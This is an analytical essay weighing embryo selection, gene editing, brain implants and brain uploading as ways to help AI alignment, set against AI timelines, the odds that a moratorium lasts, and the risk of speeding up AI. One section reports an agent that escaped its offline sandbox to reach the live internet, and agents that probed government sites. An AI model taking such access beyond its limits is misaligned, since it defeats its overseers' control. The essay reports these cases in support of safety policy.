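Larger gains require more embryos or several rounds of selection. Iterated embryo selection would fit many generations of selection into a few years. Technicians would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and choose again. The EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* describes possible gains of several standard deviations, each equal to 15 IQ points.

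Five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add 58 points with a perfect score, or 37 with the company's, if every round worked as well as the first. Later rounds would almost certainly add less, because selection uses up the genetic variation it depends on, and because a score developed on ordinary people predicts less accurately as embryos acquire combinations of genes that no living person has.

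The main obstacle is turning human stem cells into working eggs and sperm. Shulman and Bostrom reported rapid progress on this in 2014 and thought success would make very large changes possible. The technology would help even without repeated rounds of selection, since using the company's score to choose the best of 1,000 embryos would add about 16 points. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight calls the technology a priority because even an accurate score is of little use when there are few embryos to choose from.

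The EA Forum entry cites older forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, with medians of 2033 and 2036 for the first live birth from lab-grown eggs or sperm. One healthy baby would not show that five rounds of the process were safe, because cells can pick up new mutations in each round.

Parents would also have to want embryo selection. In surveys, 13 to 28 per cent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that IVF was about as unpopular before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and that approval rose sharply afterwards.

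### Gene editing and brain implants

Gene editing changes DNA directly, so parents would not have to rely on chance to produce a good embryo. But thousands of variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence, so no single edit would raise it much. Suppose, for illustration, that each edit adds a tenth of an IQ point and has a 1 per cent chance of causing serious damage. A gain of 30 points would take 300 edits, and only about 5 per cent of embryos would escape serious damage.

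Editing also requires more knowledge than selection. A genetic score can work by tracking a variant that has no effect itself but sits close to one that does, because embryos usually inherit the two together. Editing the variant that has no effect would achieve nothing. Anomaly thinks that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". Herasight sells embryo selection, so it has a reason to play down editing, but the technical barriers are real.

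A brain–computer interface could help someone who is already a scientist, without waiting for a child to grow up. Current devices are far too limited for that. According to Asimov Press, implanted electrode arrays usually record up to 1,000 neurons at a time, or about one in every 86 million in a human brain. Inserting the electrodes damages tissue, and researchers struggle to tell which neuron produced which signal. Microscopes can follow up to a million neurons, but only if researchers first engineer the cells to glow and then expose the tissue.

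All of these devices read brain activity. To make someone more intelligent, an implant would presumably have to send useful signals back to the brain, and nobody has shown that this can raise a healthy person's general intelligence. Connecting a scientist to an AI system through an implant might add little to what they can already do with a keyboard.

### The years of childhood

If parents select an embryo at the end of 2026, the child will be born in the autumn of 2027 and turn 20 in 2047. A prodigy might do useful research slightly earlier, but most scientists would not do so until about 2052. If the first baby from lab-grown eggs arrives in the mid-2030s, strongly enhanced researchers are unlikely before the late 2050s.

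More funding could speed up the development of the technology, but people enhanced as embryos would still have to grow up before they could help reduce the risk from AI. A treatment that worked on adults would therefore be far more useful to someone worried about AI than one that worked equally well on embryos. Unfortunately, only the embryo methods are making visible progress.

### Scanning a brain

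An upload would start with an adult's knowledge, so there would be no need to wait for it to grow up. Its makers would need a scan of that adult's brain and a model of how neurons behave and change. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if overlapping fields are included.

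A scan has to show individual synapses, which requires a resolution of about 15 nanometres. Electron microscopes can do this on extremely thin slices of tissue. The 2026 analysis that put the cost of running an upload at $40,000 an hour also estimates that 20 electron microscopes would need about four years to scan a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so by the same estimate, scanning one would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion.

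Expansion microscopy may be cheaper. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to between 16 and 24 times its original width, so ordinary light microscopes can pick out the synapses. They can also stain particular proteins, which helps show how a synapse works as well as where it is. At current speeds, imaging a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years. Microscopes with optics 56 times faster already exist, and if engineers could combine them with the best tissue preparation, the total would fall to about 16,000. With 16,000 microscopes, a team could finish in a year for something like $4 billion, but manufacturers currently make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year.

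Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. Correcting them took more than 3.5 hours per neuron in one sample of human cortex. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working for a year. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google, reduces the human work about 80-fold, but a whole brain would still take almost two million people a year. E11 Bio hopes to make tracing easier by giving every neuron its own combination of coloured proteins.

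Progress in brain mapping has been fast. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take 17 years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion in human proofreading alone. Writing in Asimov Press, Max Schons, who led the brain emulation report, now sees a way to do it in about five years for $100 million. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain) announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's.

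### Modelling what neurons do

Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and the best model of it can crawl but can't learn. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each one responds to its inputs or how its connections change with experience.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* identifies a lack of experimental data, rather than computing power or algorithms, as the main barrier to emulating a brain. Nobody has recorded a whole brain at the level of single cells. The best recordings of a worm cover about half its neurons for a few minutes, and only when researchers hold it still. Recordings of a freely moving worm cover less than a third, because its body twists too quickly for the software to follow.

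A 2024 simulation at Fudan University showed that computing power achieves little without data on the brain's wiring. The simulation included all 86 billion neurons of a human brain and ran on 14,000 chips at 1/120th the speed of a real brain. But the researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and the scan's resolution was about a million times too coarse to show single cells.

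Recording the activity of a whole human brain directly looks hopeless for now. Researchers can measure a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Measuring every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would require 17.2 trillion, which is 860,000 times as many. Recording capacity has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, and at that rate it would take about 85 years to reach this level.

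Schons therefore expects researchers to work out what neurons do from their structure and molecules, which can be studied in dead tissue. He called this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. Every forecast of a human emulation before the end of the century depends on this approach working or on an unexpected improvement in recording.

Learning is harder still to study because high-resolution scans destroy the tissue, so researchers can't scan the same synapse twice to see how it changed. They could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and examine different ones at different times. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many they would need, or whether neurons in a dish change the way neurons in a person do.

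Schons expects a good emulation of a fruit fly or a young fish in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects one of a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and one of a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He thinks the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation, gave similar dates in May 2026, but this adds little independent support because one of its scientists co-wrote the report with Schons.

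The late 2040s is also the date for a generic human brain, which researchers would assemble from data on many people. Alignment researchers would want an upload of a particular person whose judgement they trust. Schons considers that a further step and gives no date for it.

### The virtual fruit fly

In March 2026 a San Francisco start-up released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards some banana, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". If he was right, the first stage of Schons's timetable was already complete.

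Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company's own account, is much more modest. The team connected an existing, simplified model of the fly's 140,000 brain neurons to an existing model of its body. When the body touches virtual sugar or dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons, and activity spreads through the brain model for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads a handful of output neurons, uses their activity to move the body for 15 milliseconds, and repeats the cycle. The team chose by hand how strongly these neurons affect movement. The brain model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and the activity in its visual system has little effect on behaviour.

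The critics' main objection, in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, is that the body's controllers already generate the walking and grooming movements, and the brain model only sends commands for when to start them. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into leg movements, and the demonstration includes none of them. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty and eat when it found sugar would produce much the same video.

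This objection is decisive against the word "uploaded", because a demonstration that would look the same without the brain model is no evidence that the model works. Better evidence for the model came in 2024, when its activity in response to sugar roughly matched recordings from real flies. That result suggests that wiring alone determines much of what a brain does, at least for simple reflexes.

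Andregg replied that uploading comes in levels. His critics answered that by this standard the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload, so the word no longer meant much. Even Carboncopies, a foundation devoted to brain emulation, responded by calling for careful definitions and agreed tests of success. Andregg's company now wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years. *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* calls this goal ambitious, which understates the difficulty.

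Readers of the critics' article disagreed about how accurately an upload must model individual neurons, which affects estimates of lead times. One thought large brains might tolerate rough models, just as artificial neural networks keep working after parts are removed or simplified. If so, researchers could skip much of the slow work of measuring each type of cell. Another replied that this works when the errors are independent and cancel out, but that leaving out a chemical mechanism shifts every neuron in the same direction. A microgram of LSD in the brain can change a person's whole state of mind. The first reader answered that a small dish of neurons would reveal such a large error. That may be true of LSD, but the dish wouldn't reveal an error that takes months to show up in someone's personality.

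### When AI might arrive

The shortest prominent forecasts of AI progress leave no time for human enhancement or uploading. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They meant AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

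Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. They took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. The estimate is rough, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4 per cent, and they have not worked out why the model was wrong.

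The same group has made mistakes in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in the group's best-known scenario, a figure they later revised to 75 per cent. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Errors of a year or two matter greatly to an AI developer but make almost no difference to embryo selection, which could produce results before advanced AI arrives only if the forecast were about 20 years too early.

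Other forecasters also expect advanced AI soon. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028. He uses the term for AI that can do the kinds of thinking people ordinarily can, a lower standard than beating experts.

The philosopher Toby Ord is more doubtful, and told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. He said further progress might depend on rare creative ideas, which AI had not yet shown it could produce. Even a brilliant AI might also lack skills that people learn only through years in a job. His median date for AI that was capable of taking over the world and had at least doubled the pace of science was 2038, though he couldn't rule out such AI arriving within nine months. He chose this standard because it marks the deadline for alignment.

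Ord spoke four months before METR's estimate, so his date doesn't reflect it. But even if he is right, in 2038 a child from an embryo selected now would be 10 or 11, and Schons's human emulation would still be about a decade away. Neither route would be ready in time unless AI arrived well after Ord's median or somebody delayed it.

Alignment research can produce its first benefits much sooner. The AI agents that Chen and colleagues tested took at most two days to find ways of reducing known kinds of bad behaviour. Nobody knows how long it will take to make a superintelligence safe, but Muehlhauser guessed in 2013 that it would take 50 to 150 years. The fairest comparison is therefore between today's researchers starting now and more capable ones starting around 2050. If the problem would take today's researchers a century, the later group could still finish first, provided there was enough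 time for either group to finish.

### Whether AI could shorten the wait

If AI transforms research within a few years, it should speed up biology too. Schons was sceptical about how much this would help. Emulation involves dozens of steps that depend on earlier ones, and many require handling tissue at a pace set by chemistry. Suppose a 20-year project includes four years of waiting for cells to grow and chemicals to soak in. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take four years.

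The 2026 analysis of uploading considers what would happen if AGI arrived tomorrow. AI could trace neurons, design experiments and write better simulations almost immediately. But neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature, and researchers would have to test the whole process on mice before they scanned a person. The scan destroys the brain, so they couldn't rescan it if they had missed a molecule that turned out to matter. Preparing the tissue would take several weeks however many machines they had, and finishing the imaging in three months instead of a year would take four times as many microscopes.

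If every step worked the first time and someone spent around $10 billion on equipment, the upload could be ready in about six months. It would more likely take over a year. That schedule would leave little time to check whether the upload stays the same person. Even if it ran at five times human speed, watching it for five years of its own life would take another year.

The analysis gives good reasons to doubt that a superintelligence could find a quicker method, such as scanning a living brain. Ordinary brain imaging resolves details of about 100 micrometres, nearly 7,000 times coarser than the scan requires, and no known signal could carry that much information out of living tissue without damaging it.

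AI could speed up human enhancement by improving polygenic scores, working out how to grow eggs from stem cells, and making gene editing safer, but the resulting children would still take about 20 years to grow up. AI might save more time by finding a drug or gene therapy for adults, although doctors would need time to discover whether it had harmful effects.

In all these cases, the help comes from AI that is already very capable. An upload that arrives a year after AGI is too late to make the first AGI safe, and could help only if developers stopped short of superintelligence while they waited for the upload. If AI develops on the timeline that Lifland and colleagues expect, developers would have to delay superintelligence until at least late 2028 for uploads, and until the late 2040s for children from embryos selected today.

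## Whether AI development could be delayed long enough

If AGI is only a few years away, enhancement and uploading can lower the risk only if somebody stops AI developers from going on to build superintelligence. Supporters of enhancement therefore usually call for a moratorium as well.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that enhancement is "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032". They don't expect enhanced researchers to win a race against AI companies, so they would first shut down frontier AI development. People who dislike enhancement can also support a shutdown, and argue about the rest of the plan once the immediate danger is over.

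This means more groups could support a halt, but it leaves open when the halt would end. Bostrom noted that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. A government giving up the benefits of advanced AI would want to know under what conditions it could have them later. The halt could end when enhanced researchers have solved alignment, but that condition has no date, and the signatories would have to agree on whether the researchers had succeeded.

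In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder could not see how uploads would be relevant if developers remained free to compete. The one-year schedule for uploading relies on AGI, so it needs a different kind of halt, in which developers stop after building AGI but before building superintelligence. They would be most tempted to continue at that point. Halting before AGI would avoid that problem, but uploads would then arrive in the late 2040s at the earliest.

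Alignment research would also benefit from a halt but would depend on it less. If a moratorium collapsed after ten years, alignment researchers would have had ten more years to work, while the oldest children born from embryos selected at its start would be about nine.

### A company's pause and an enforced halt

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent that should have had only an offline copy of the web found a gap in the network controls and reached the live internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company stopped the agent's training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and done more security testing. OpenAI later reported that the pause ended on 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents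 probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) described it as the company's second pause in three months, and OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again.

A leading developer can evidently stop its most valuable work at short notice. But OpenAI decided for itself what to stop and when to start again, and nothing obliged its rivals to stop. Enhancement would need a moratorium that bound every developer able to build frontier AI, in every country. Inspectors would have to check compliance, and no company could end the moratorium alone.

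António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, drew the same distinction that month. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he warned voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, uneven and impossible to verify.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and added that "Progress will still seem fast". A slowdown like this could help alignment research a great deal. If AGI were three years away and every developer halved its speed, alignment researchers would have six years. If enhanced researchers needed 25 years to be ready, developers would have to work at less than an eighth of their present speed for them to be ready before AGI.

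### The case that a halt is attainable

Some of the people with the most to lose from slowing AI development have called for it. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

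Their agreement makes sense even if each of them still wants to win. Competition discourages a company from slowing down alone, because it would fall behind its rivals. But it also gives companies a reason to want an enforced limit, which would slow all of them and leave their relative positions unchanged.

Altman went further at the UN Security Council later in September. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. Taken literally, this means a moratorium on superintelligence until someone has such evidence, which nobody does yet. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems for verification between states.

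Many governments have moved in the same direction. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to share information about AI dangers. In November, Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

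Politicians who wanted to slow AI development would have public support. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly.

Enforcement is also more practical than for most software, because training a leading model takes a huge data centre full of specialised chips, which inspectors could find and count. If a serious accident persuaded the United States and China to act together, they could stop most frontier development without watching every programmer.

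### The case that it is not

The United States is the largest obstacle, because most of the leading developers are there. It rejected international controls on AI at the September meeting, while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay ahead. In November, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders the United States opposed any form of robust regulation.

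Companies are divided too. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and Meta want to press ahead at full speed. The agreement Trump reached with technology executives in September was mainly about self-regulation.

International agreements so far ask for much less than a halt. The most developed is the Paris Call, a declaration from 9 November. The published text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. Developers promise to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. This would be useful in a moratorium, but the text sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk that would oblige anyone to shut a model down. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc,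 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration lacked enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Guterres's proposed framework would be broader, but the elements he described in Barbados were a shared understanding of the risks, independent evaluation of powerful systems and more openness about incidents. Countries could agree to all of these within a year and still let development continue.

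The polls are weaker evidence of public support for a long halt than for a slowdown. A person can think that AI is moving too fast and still be unwilling to give up better medicines or higher pay for 25 years. Support for a halt may also fade if it works, because every year people will notice the benefits they are missing but not the catastrophe it prevented.

Enforcement would probably also get harder. If, for example, better algorithms each year halved the computing power needed for a dangerous system, developers would need only about a thousandth as much after ten years, and inspectors would have to watch far smaller sites. Governments could restrict research on algorithms too, but such research is much harder to monitor than a data centre.

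The events of 2026 make a short halt after a serious accident look more plausible. They give much less support to a halt lasting decades, which would have to survive several changes of government in every major country.

### How long a moratorium would survive

The longer a programme takes, the less likely a moratorium is to last until it finishes. In a simple model where a moratorium collapses at a constant rate *h* per year, the chance that it lasts *T* years is e^(−*hT*), where e is about 2.718. The table compares an enhancement programme that starts with embryos, which takes about 25 years to produce researchers, with an upload that takes one year once AGI exists and a hypothetical treatment for adults that takes ten.

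| Rate of collapse per year | Lasts 1 year | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 78% |
| 5% | 95% | 61% | 29% |
| 10% | 90% | 37% | 8% |
| 20% | 82% | 14% | 0.7% |

At a collapse rate of 5 per cent a year, the moratorium would have a 29 per cent chance of lasting the 25 years the first enhanced children would need to grow up and train. If they then needed ten years to solve alignment, the chance that it lasted long enough would fall to 17 per cent. For an even chance of lasting 25 years, the rate would have to be below 2.8 per cent a year.

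These figures also assume that the moratorium starts. If the chance of that were, for example, 20 per cent, a 29 per cent chance of survival would fall to about 6 per cent overall.

At a 5 per cent rate, shortening a slow programme from 25 years to 20 raises the chance of finishing in time from 29 to 37 per cent. Shortening it to ten years, perhaps by treating adults, raises the chance to 61 per cent.

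The rate at which a moratorium would collapse may not be constant. Cheaper computing would raise it over time, while experienced inspectors and settled habits of compliance would lower it. If the rate is constant but equally likely to be 1 per cent or 20 per cent a year, the chance of lasting 25 years is 39 per cent, the average of 78 per cent at the lower rate and 0.7 per cent at the higher. Almost all of that chance comes from the possibility that the moratorium is very stable. If the rate were known to be 10.5 per cent, the average of the two, the chance would be only about 7 per cent. Someone who has little idea how stable a moratorium would be should therefore be less pessimistic than someone who is sure that the rate is about 10 per cent.

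### What money for uploading would buy

djbinder used the same model to estimate the return on investing in uploading before AGI arrives. The first step is to work out how much sooner the money would make an upload available. The slowest part of the work after AGI is learning how neurons behave and change. djbinder thought this would need AI close to AGI, so little of it could be done in advance, and AI would soon make most earlier research obsolete.

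If AGI is ten years away, djbinder expected the whole field to spend about $600 million by then and save two months. An extra $100 million would be about 15 per cent of the total and could account for 0.3 months, or nine days. If AGI is only three years away, the $100 million would be half of the total, but the field would save only half a month, so the extra money would account for 0.25 months. The date of AGI therefore makes little difference over this range.

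Those nine days matter only if the moratorium collapses during them. The investment makes no difference if the moratorium is very stable, because the upload arrives in time anyway, or if it is very unstable, because it collapses before the upload is ready even with the investment. If an upload takes *T* months and the investment brings it forward by *Δ* months, the chance that this makes the difference is about *hΔ*e^(−*hT*), where *h* is here the rate of collapse per month. This chance is greatest when *h* = 1/*T*, so that the moratorium's expected length equals the time needed to build the upload. With *T* = 12 and *Δ* = 0.3, the maximum is 0.3/(12e), or about 0.9 per cent.

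A moratorium is unlikely to have exactly that expected length, so djbinder used 0.3 per cent as a more reasonable figure. In the model, 0.3 per cent corresponds to an expected length of either about seven years or just under four months.

djbinder then put the chance that uploads would be useful at 10 per cent, and the chance that world politics would permit a moratorium in that case at another 10 per cent. Together they give a 1 per cent chance of a world in which the investment could matter. In that world, djbinder assumed that getting uploads before the moratorium collapsed would cut existential risk by 10 percentage points, or 1,000 basis points. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.)

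Multiplying 0.3 per cent by 1 per cent by 1,000 basis points gives a reduction in existential risk of 0.03 basis points, or about three in a million, for $100 million. That is 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. With eight billion people alive, preventing extinction with a probability of three in a million saves 24,000 lives on average, at about $4,000 each. Health services in rich countries often pay far more than that to save a life. djbinder's conclusion that the investment is probably not cost-effective therefore depends on there being better ways to reduce existential risk with the same money.

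The return falls quickly as the investment grows. djbinder estimated that $10 million would save 0.15 months, half as much as $100 million would. That is a return of 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, which djbinder thought might be good enough to fund. Investing $1 billion would save only half a month and return 0.05 basis points per billion dollars, well below what a funder should accept.

### Which assumptions could change the verdict

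djbinder called the model deliberately very stylised, and several of its inputs are guesses that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The next table changes one input at a time for the $100 million investment.

| Change to the estimate | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.3 |
| Moratorium collapses at 5% a year | 0.12 |
| Moratorium has the most favourable rate of collapse | 0.9 |
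| Chance of a moratorium is 50%, not 10% | 1.5 |
| Investment saves three months, not nine days | 3 |
| Chance that uploads are useful is 1%, not 10% | 0.03 |
| Uploads cut risk by 1 percentage point, not 10 | 0.03 |

If 1.5 is good enough for a $10 million grant, it should be good enough for a larger one. A much higher chance of a moratorium would therefore reverse the conclusion about a $100 million grant. So would finding that work done now could save months after AGI, for example by showing which molecules a scan has to record. But someone who accepts djbinder's doubts about whether uploads would be trustworthy or affordable might put the chance that uploads would be useful well below 10 per cent, in which case even the $10 million grant looks like a poor use of money.

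The model also suggests that the money might be better spent campaigning for a moratorium. If a campaign raised the chance of a moratorium from 10 to 11 per cent, and a moratorium were likely to last the year that an upload takes, existential risk would fall by about 0.9 basis points on djbinder's other figures. That is 30 times the benefit of spending $100 million on uploading, even if the moratorium's only effect were to give uploads time to arrive. Nobody knows what it would cost to raise the chance by one percentage point, but a $100 million campaign would only have to raise it by about a thirtieth of a point to do as much good as spending the money on uploading.

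## Whether each route also speeds up dangerous AI

djbinder's estimate of what $100 million would do for uploading counted only the benefit, a reduction in existential risk of about three in a million. Anyone weighing a route also has to subtract its spillover. When the benefit is this small, even a minor contribution to dangerous AI could make the investment a mistake.

### Brain-inspired AI before uploads

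Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports an informal poll from a 2009 workshop, in which the vast majority of participants believed that uploading would allow a safer entry to AGI. The Singularity Institute held another workshop in 2011. According to Salamon and Muehlhauser's summary, that group's best guess was that humanity should not accelerate the technologies behind uploading. Muehlhauser repeated this view in *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?*, writing that accelerating emulation probably increases the risk from AI.

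The 2011 group decided against accelerating uploading because more work on it would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, which seemed worse, other things being equal. The group admitted that its way of collecting opinions had many shortcomings. Wei Dai asked whether the same argument also ruled out accelerating AI built from scratch. Muehlhauser agreed, and said that people should speed up only the parts that make AI safer.

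The two workshops' conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because uploads could be the best kind of machine intelligence to get first even if money spent pursuing them mostly produces something worse. That would most likely be neuromorphic AI, which borrows from the brain's design without copying any particular person. It might have much of a brain's ability without any person's values. Bostrom considered it the least safe route to AGI.

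The 2011 participants gave humanity roughly a 14 per cent chance of a good outcome if AI built from scratch came first. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 50 per cent if uploads come first and 5 per cent if neuromorphic AI does. If brain research overtakes AI built from scratch and has a 20 per cent chance of ending in uploads rather than neuromorphic AI, the chance of a good outcome is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 5 = 14 per cent, the same as for AI built from scratch. If uploads are less likely than that, brain research lowers the chance of a good outcome, even without counting the time lost.

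A LessWrong reader doubted that neuromorphic AI would come so easily, arguing that a good model of a neuron gets you no closer to a mind than a transistor gets you to an AI program. Another reader replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for building intelligence, that the brain is a working example of how to connect them, and that researchers will be able to simulate its simpler parts long before the whole. Daniel Eth argued that nanoscale neural probes, tiny devices for recording what neurons do, might still help uploading more than neuromorphic AI. A faithful copy of a brain needs such recordings more than a loose imitation does.

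### Harmful until it is finished

The forum essay that calls emulation research harmful by default makes the 2011 worry much more general. According to the essay, any project will produce partial emulations before it can run a whole brain, and these could include an accurate long-term model of a single neuron. AI companies will take any partial results that are powerful, because their business is finding uses for them, and a project without powerful results is still far from an upload. On this account, the research does harm until it is almost complete, and most projects will stall well before then.

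Machine learning makes the problem worse. Researchers who can't measure how some part of the brain works may train an artificial network to imitate it. The resulting upload might behave like the original person for 30 seconds and then drift as it learns in ways a human brain doesn't. It would have lost the human values that were the reason for building it, and AI companies would have learned how to combine brain data with their own methods.

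The essayist considered several ways to keep uploading research from speeding up dangerous AI and found none convincing. A sealed project could keep its partial results secret, but probably not for the many years it would need. Researchers could try to copy a brain without understanding it, but anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a useful piece of cortex. They could leave out the slow processes by which neurons learn, which may be the most valuable part for AI developers, but an upload that can't learn would be of little use.

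Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, is already trying to make the discovery the essayist fears. A neuroscientist it employs has described the aim as discovering the brain's "core algorithm". The essayist conceded that if Flourish succeeds first, an uploading project would have little left to reveal. Mapping the brain's wiring without working out how the brain learns might also be helpful on balance.

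### An acceleration of one day

djbinder reached a much milder conclusion. Spending $100 million on uploading before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day.

djbinder estimates that spending $100 million on the relevant neuroscience would speed up AI progress by about 0.8 days, or 0.2 to 4 days under low and high assumptions. The estimate multiplies the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience by the share of a year's neuroscience spending that $100 million represents. djbinder reviewed the main advances in deep learning since 1958 and found a strong influence from neuroscience in only two, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks of 1989. A generous count credits neuroscience with 20 per cent of the progress over the whole period, about 5 per cent over the past 15 years, and almost none over the past five. djbinder settled on 3 per cent. The world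 spends $1 billion to $2 billion a year on the relevant neuroscience, so $100 million is about 7 per cent of one year's spending. Three per cent of 7 per cent of a year is 0.8 days.

The result of this calculation doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. If AGI is twice as far away, the $100 million is half as large a share of the neuroscience done by then, but neuroscience has twice as much AI progress to contribute to.

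djbinder and the essayist hardly disagree about the past. The essayist accepts that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, and explains this by how little anyone understands the brain so far. A project that came close to a real upload would change that. djbinder did consider a sudden discovery: a 20 per cent chance per decade of one that saves AI developers five years is worth one year in ten, which is where the high figure of 10 per cent comes from. But the calculation still treats money for uploading like any other money for neuroscience, although uploading research aims at the very parts of the brain that AI developers would most like to copy. An expected acceleration of 0.8 days is equivalent to about one chance in 900 of bringing AGI forward by two years. Somebody who put that chance at 1 per cent would expect to lose a week.

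Bringing AGI forward by even a single day, which djbinder called essentially negligible, may do more harm than the investment does good, because the benefit is also tiny. If an extra year before AGI would lower existential risk by one percentage point, losing 0.8 days would raise it by about 0.22 basis points, seven times the 0.03 basis points that the investment was supposed to remove. The harm outweighs the benefit if an extra year lowers risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points, and people who think alignment researchers are running out of time must surely value a year at more than that.

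If uploading succeeded completely, uploads could work on AGI as well as on alignment. In the discussion of the 2011 workshop, one participant argued that uploading would therefore leave the race much as it was, unless people who care about safety controlled most of the uploads. Dai thought a race for uploading would at least be fairer, because safe AI is so much harder to build than unsafe AI that its builders need a large lead, whereas a small lead might be enough to get control of uploading. The winner would then have no urgent need for AGI and could take time to think.

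### Enhanced people in the AI industry

An enhancement programme could speed up AI if some of the enhanced people went to work on it. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists every plausible reason to think enhancement would raise the risk, including some that tsvibt, who wrote it, doesn't believe. It divides work on AI capabilities roughly into "red" research, which scales up proven ideas in huge training runs, and "blue" research, which looks for new ones. Blue research would gain most directly from cleverer people because it depends more on difficult ideas than on money. Red research would also gain if they joined it. AI companies offer money and prestige, and talented people keep joining them despite years of public warnings.

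If enhancement depends on a long moratorium, blue research is the greater worry because inspectors would find it the hardest to detect. Governments would be keeping the moratorium in place for the enhanced people, who would also be the most capable of undermining it.

The extra intelligence might also help alignment less than it helps work on improving AI. People improving AI can combine their ideas and pursue different ones in parallel. Results in alignment are more often reasons why an approach can't work, and a newcomer has to understand many of them before contributing. Alignment also requires patience, humility and judgement, which IQ measures badly. tsvibt concluded that having more fairly clever people would favour AI companies, while alignment would benefit mainly from a greater number of extremely clever people.

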